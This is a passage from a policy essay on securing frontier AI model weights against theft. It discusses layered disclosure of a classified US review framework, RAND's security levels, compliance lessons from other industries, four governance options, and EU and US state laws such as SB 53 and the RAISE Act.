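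The industry letter also asks policymakers not to treat distillation in general as theft. It acknowledges that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and calls for narrower legal and commercial remedies for them. The US agencies' warning depends on a similar distinction, though the two sides would probably disagree about how to classify particular cases.

### Talking to a suspected thief

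A threat analysis that names a state as the likely thief is difficult to discuss with that state. If the US and Chinese governments met to discuss model security, an American list of suspected Chinese operations would probably end the meeting and might reveal how the Americans had detected those operations.

RAND's attacker classes avoid part of this problem because they describe people, time and money rather than countries. The evidence behind them also covers the United States as well as its rivals. RAND cites a suggestion by the FBI's director that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. American and Chinese officials could agree on the definition of OC5 even if it made the Americans think of China and the Chinese think of the NSA.

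The two governments might also agree about OC3, since neither would want a criminal syndicate or a terrorist group to have a model that could attack its power grid. A common threat picture could include attack vectors, methods for scoring them and the controls for SL3. RAND has already published much of this, so discussing it reveals little.

Controls against criminals also hinder spies. Better checks on suppliers, for example, would make it harder for both to steal a Chinese developer's weights. A government that hopes to steal its rival's weights would make that theft harder by helping the rival reach SL3, and would have even less reason to help with SL4. Co-operation is worthwhile only if each government fears theft by criminals more than it values its own chance of stealing the other's weights, and neither is likely to say so openly.

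A narrower arrangement might be easier. Each government could agree to warn the other if it found that criminals had a stolen model, without disclosing who stole the model or how it found out. The warning would give the other government time to protect likely targets. The arrangement would be of little use if the other government had stolen the model.

The secrecy also affects allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists, among the unanswered questions about the US framework, whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has an interest in the answer, since it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. A one-sentence public statement would answer this without revealing anything about the benchmark. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that there is a wider shift in which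 decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

### Three layers of disclosure

Most of these disputes are about particular kinds of information, and treating a whole document as either public or secret makes them harder to resolve. A layered design would sort the contents instead:

| Layer | Who can read it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public method and levels | Anyone | Definitions of attackers and security levels, how experts reached their scores and where they disagreed, the level each developer claims, which copies of the weights it covers, and who checked |
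| Restricted findings | Regulators, auditors and companies that share a weakness | Which controls failed, how far a practice attack got, who must fix the problem and by when |
| Classified intelligence | Cleared officials, a few cleared company staff, and overseers in Congress | Which states are targeting which developers, how agencies know, how confident they are, and the exact tests and threshold for covered models |

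The public layer has to be detailed enough for people without a clearance to argue about how much risk is acceptable. To argue that a model capable of shutting down a power grid should have SL4 protection, they need to know roughly what the model can do and what SL4 would stop, but they don't need secrets such as the name of a spy.

The layers are useful only if information moves between them. When classified intelligence leads officials to conclude that a model needs SL4, they should publish that conclusion even if they cannot give the reason. Otherwise the public won't know why a company is spending heavily or delaying a product. Restricted findings should also become public, but only after a delay, because thieves could use the news that a developer has dropped from SL3 to SL2 to choose a target. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they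 publish it. A similar deadline, perhaps 90 days, would protect the developer while it fixes the problem but prevent it from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

Under this design, much of the unpublished framework would probably become public. The June order already discloses the 30-day limit, the role of trusted partners and the NSA director's power to decide. Publishing any part of the framework that repeats these details could hardly damage national security. The government could also publish how to submit a model, how it chooses partners, how a developer can contest a decision, and what security level applies to weights the government holds. It could withhold partners' names until the model's general release, since hackers might target a company known to have early access. The tests and the threshold would stay classified, but the government would publish a general description of the abilities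 they measure.

The people who decide what to release will tend to withhold too much, because they may be blamed for a leak but rarely for an unnecessary secret. US law already requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. In this case the government said it could separate nothing from the 60 pages. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked agencies that could not separate the exempt material to state what proportion of the document it made up and how it was spread through the text. Any layered scheme would benefit from the same rule. It would also need someone with access to the whole document and no stake in hiding it, such as a judge or an inspector general, to check the answer.

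## Voluntary commitments, certification or law

Publishing the rules would not settle whether developers have to follow them. In the United States, developers still mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their weights. The alternative is a compliance regime, which sets security requirements, checks whether companies meet them and imposes consequences if they don't. Other US industries have had such regimes for decades, and Mitch and colleagues studied several to see what might work for AI.

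### Lessons from other industries

The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. (Mitch and colleagues count seven regimes, but one of their tables lists eight.) All of them had four elements in some form:

- **Leadership and capacity:** a body with the legal authority, expertise and staff to run the regime
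- **Security requirements:** a statement of what companies have to do or achieve
- **Verification:** audits, tests or reports that show whether they have done it
- **Enforcement:** fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity

If any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common.

The electricity grid shows what legal authority can add. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario blacked out more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then created a body called NERC to promote voluntary reliability measures. Some power companies did not fully follow these measures, and NERC could not compel them to. It asked for legal powers, and in 2005, after the grid's largest blackout, Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules. The industry still helps to write the standards, which the federal government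 approves and enforces. Although the standards became binding, a 2019 federal review found that they still omitted some recognised good practice in cybersecurity.

The health-record rules known as HIPAA were mandatory but weakly verified. In the early years the health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators. The Defense Department also let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which is part of SL1 on RAND's scale for model weights.

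An AI regulator would have an easier job in one respect, because there are few frontier developers and it could inspect each of them. But it might wait a long time for the legal power to do so. Congress took 40 years after the first great blackout to act on the grid, even though everyone notices a blackout. A theft of weights could go unnoticed, so the public may never press as hard for a law.

These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes made companies hardest to attack.

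### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern the security of advanced AI and rated each on three criteria. The last column shows how well each option avoids burdening industry, so "high" means a light burden.

| Option | Who sets the rules | Who has to follow them | What failure costs | Security | Compliance | Avoids burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, suspension of training or release, public disclosure | High | High | Low |
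| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the agency that approves cloud services | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | Suspension or loss of federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
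| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Each developer for itself, with government help | Nobody | No formal penalty | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are informed guesses about schemes that do not exist. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people for the study, and relatively few of them worked at AI developers at the time.

#### Government-enforced standards

Under the first option, the regulator would sort developers into three tiers by how much computing they used to train a model. Developers above 10²⁶ operations (the arithmetic steps in training) would have to defend against attacks by states, and government teams would test their defenses by trying to break in. The middle tier would have yearly audits. Developers below 10²³ operations would register their models and certify their own compliance.

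The lowest tier looks like a mistake because it has no lower limit. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls for every covered developer could roughly match SL3. Taken literally, this would require a university group with a small model to meet that standard and then certify its own compliance. Self-certification failed for health records and defence contractors. A regulator could fix this by exempting small models.

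A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical one. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for moderate violations such as late reports. For critical ones they would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day that the problem continued. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the cap would be $100 million:

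days until a critical violation reaches the cap = ($100 million − $10 million) ÷ $5 million = 18

After that, the company would face no further fines for delay. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would pay at most $2 million, even if its weights were just as dangerous. The power to halt training or a product launch is therefore a more serious threat to both companies than fines. But a regulator might hesitate to use it, since the existing regimes mostly punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations.

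#### Authorisation for federal use

The second option works through government purchasing and would not need a new law. The government would assign each use of a model to one of three tiers, which Mitch and colleagues match to RAND's security levels:

| Tier | Kind of government data | Harm if someone tampers with the model | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial data, such as personnel records | Moderate | SL1 to SL3 |
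| Moderate | Law enforcement data, or security data for critical transport and infrastructure | Serious | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data, such as intelligence analysis | Severe or catastrophic | SL5 |

If the December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, both companies would qualify only for the low tier. The government would have to stop using their models for police and intelligence work, or grant so many exceptions that the tiers meant little. Agencies were in a similar position when the existing programme for cloud services was slow to approve suppliers, and some agencies used unapproved ones.

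This option is also aimed mainly at the risk that someone might alter a model and mislead the government, rather than at theft, so its tiers depend on what data the agency gives the model. A model that could help a thief attack a power grid would need only SL1 to SL3 if agencies used it just for personnel records. The scheme would still be useful, because a developer that reached SL4 to win a police contract would probably give the same weights that protection for all its customers.

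#### Industry certification

Under the third option, developers would write the standards and outside auditors would check compliance. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the auditors' findings. Developers would know which measures are practical and could update the rules quickly. However, they might not join if the standards were strict, and a certificate based on lenient standards would provide little assurance.

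Certification can also fail when its checks are unreliable. The payment card industry's own scheme uses automated scanners to look for weaknesses, but independent tests found that some scanners missed known flaws. As a result, businesses with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

#### Self-regulation with government help

The fourth option leaves decisions to developers but offers them government help they cannot easily buy. Besides threat intelligence, Mitch and colleagues suggest lending them government teams that practise breaking into networks. Some of these teams know from classified reports how particular states operate in cyberattacks, and they can take longer than commercial testers, whose projects typically last two to three months. CISA's team once spent eight months on one federal agency. But a developer may not want to show officials its weaknesses, and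 CISA's team lost staff to budget cuts in early 2025.

The government could also help vet employees. When chemical plants had to check staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, the checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. For AI developers, officials could look for ties to foreign intelligence services and return a pass or fail. Full security clearances would be more thorough but are open only to US citizens, and AI research depends heavily on people born abroad. A watchlist can also contain mistakes, and it would not catch an employee who takes a bribe after being checked.

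### What the law requires now

European and US state rules now mention the security of weights. None of the provisions described here sets a fixed level such as SL3.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that signs must define a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two groups roughly match the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. The goal must also cover states if the developer expects them to attack, and a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it does not expect this.

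The developer must then adopt security measures that meet its goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the aims of these measures, which include preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same thing. It must explain its choices to the EU's AI Office, including how far they align with relevant standards or guidance. The code cites RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance.

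The code exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. If open models are less than a year behind, a model's weights might need protection under the code for about a year. But the exemption does not make clear how to compare a model with an open one if it is worse at most things but better at designing a weapon.

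Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall.

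California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure model weights but doesn't set a level of security they must reach. Its fullest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They may redact details to protect their security, but must explain why.

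A developer could therefore publish a plan that amounts to SL1 and still comply with the law. But it must also follow its own framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If it promises SL3, the state can enforce that promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A promise of two-person approval for every copy of the weights is easier to break than a promise to "use appropriate measures", and a breach is easier to prove.

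Developers' frameworks were already vague before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. The scores cover written commitments on all catastrophic risks, so a developer with good security and a short document would score badly. The scores are better evidence of how much a state could enforce than of how secure the weights are.

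According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue, a tenth of the cap that Mitch and colleagues suggest.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Other harm from a stolen model could count separately if it were catastrophic. A developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would not have to report the theft itself under this law, even though a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

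New York began with a stricter approach. The RAISE Act originally required large developers to have "reasonable" technical, physical and administrative protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court could have found a company's security inadequate even if the company had kept all its promises. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* shows that it now requires a framework covering the security of unreleased weights, in much the same terms as SB 53. Developers will have to report incidents within 72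 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could show whether a company follows its published plan, but they cannot fix weaknesses in the plan itself.

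Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to secure their weights. The White House accord and the unpublished review framework are voluntary. In August 2026 Nolan reported on a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian body. Lori Trahan, a House sponsor, said this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

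### Should governments require more?

Anne Neuberger, who thinks AI companies should be required to do a lot more on security, used to lead intelligence operations at the NSA, so she knows what a capable state can do. The main argument for her position is about competition. Suppose two rival developers could each isolate their most sensitive systems, but doing so would delay them by three months. Neither would fall behind if both did it, but a developer that did it alone would lose three months to its rival. Each is therefore better off not isolating its systems yet, whatever the other does, even if both would like the whole industry to be more secure. A rule requiring both to do it removes this problem.

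Developers bound by a rule still have to compete with rivals it does not cover. Mitch and colleagues note that developers in China may not face similar standards. This is a good reason to consider how much a rule slows developers down, but it is also a reason to act, because a Chinese rival that can steal the weights does not need to catch up on its own.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rated both companies below SL3, also wants the government to do more. She argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, according to Free Press Journal. Such support is closer to RAND's fourth option than to a mandate. A government could do both, and it would be in a better position to require protection against states if it also explained how those states attack.

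Opponents of mandates can point to defence contracting, where start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say that the security rules are a serious barrier, and some avoid defence work because of them. The burden is smaller for frontier developers, because a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford a security team. California's revenue threshold protects small developers almost completely, but it also exempts a small company that holds very dangerous weights. A rule based on how dangerous a model is would handle both cases better, if regulators could agree on how to measure the danger.

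Mandates often encourage box-ticking, which is another objection to them, but so do voluntary schemes, as the payment card certificates show. The objection is about verification. A company that knows a skilled team will try to steal its weights has less reason to install controls just for show. Some people also find detailed rules helpful. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the strict rules for handling classified information were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt.

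The objection that rules go out of date is the hardest to answer. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants found it no longer relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023. Rules based on computing power could go out of date faster. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in eight months by one that takes 10²⁶, which does not exceed California's threshold. From 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

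Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes giving federal agencies the power to set and enforce standards for companies. An agency with enough expert staff can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can change a law. A rule requiring practice attacks would need changing even less often, because the tests could get harder as attackers improve.

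### What security costs in speed

Rosen said protecting weights from states would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow research. An engineer on an isolated network cannot directly download a new software tool, and a researcher without access to a colleague's results may repeat a failed experiment.

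How much this matters depends partly on how likely a theft is. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and isolation would slow its research by 20 percent. In a year it would make 9.6 months of progress instead of 12, and so lose 2.4 months of its lead. If the rival stole the weights, the developer might lose all eight months at once. If staying ahead is all that matters, isolation is worthwhile only when it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than:

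2.4 ÷ 8 = 30 percentage points

If isolation slowed research by only 5 percent, the developer would lose 0.6 months, and a cut of 7.5 points would be enough. The calculation probably overstates the loss from a theft, because the rival would get a finished model but not all the know-how needed to build the next one. It also leaves out what the rival, or anyone it passes the weights to, might do with the model.

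Nobody has published a good measurement of how much security work slows AI development. One of the few public figures comes from Anthropic, which delayed a training run by at least six weeks while it moved staff to security work. That delay reflects a rapid catch-up, which may slow development more than building security in from the start.

Research also slows much more at the higher security levels. SL3 is the first level at which RAND calls for software that lets researchers use weights without copying them, and this software need not slow them down much. The isolated sites and escorted visitors required at SL5 certainly would. Concern about speed is therefore a weak objection to requiring SL3 but a strong one to requiring SL5 for every frontier model. A developer can limit the delay by isolating only its most dangerous models, though these are often the ones its researchers most want to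 use.

### How much harm to expect

Even if everyone agreed about costs and attackers, they could still disagree about mandates. The value of a security measure depends on what a theft would do to the company and to everyone else:

value = reduction in the chance of theft × (harm to the company + harm to others)

Suppose a measure costs $300 million, including the cost of delays, and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure is worth $200 million to the company, so the company will not buy it. If a theft would also do $2 billion of harm to other people, the measure is worth $600 million in total, and there is a good case for requiring it. If the harm to others would be only $200 million, the measure is worth $240 million in total, and requiring it would waste money.

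In this example, the case for a mandate starts when the expected harm to others reaches $500 million. A 50 percent chance that the theft leads to a $1 billion disaster would be enough, as would a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion one. Most people have no firm basis for saying whether the chance of the $50 billion disaster is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, but at 0.1 percent the expected harm would be $50 million, well below the threshold.

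Threat analysis mainly helps estimate the likelihood of theft. RAND's scores and levels show roughly which attackers a measure might stop, and threat intelligence shows whether those attackers are trying to steal weights. Neither measures how much harm a thief would do. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear power, has little history of private security failures that hurt the public, so the choice between voluntary commitments, certification and law may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk. They think government rules and strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter schemes may be enough if the risks are moderate.

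People who disagree about how much harm stolen model weights would cause can still agree on some requirements. One of the least burdensome would be for developers to report any theft of frontier weights to the government confidentially, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This would hardly slow research, and it would give both sides better evidence when they next debate stricter rules.
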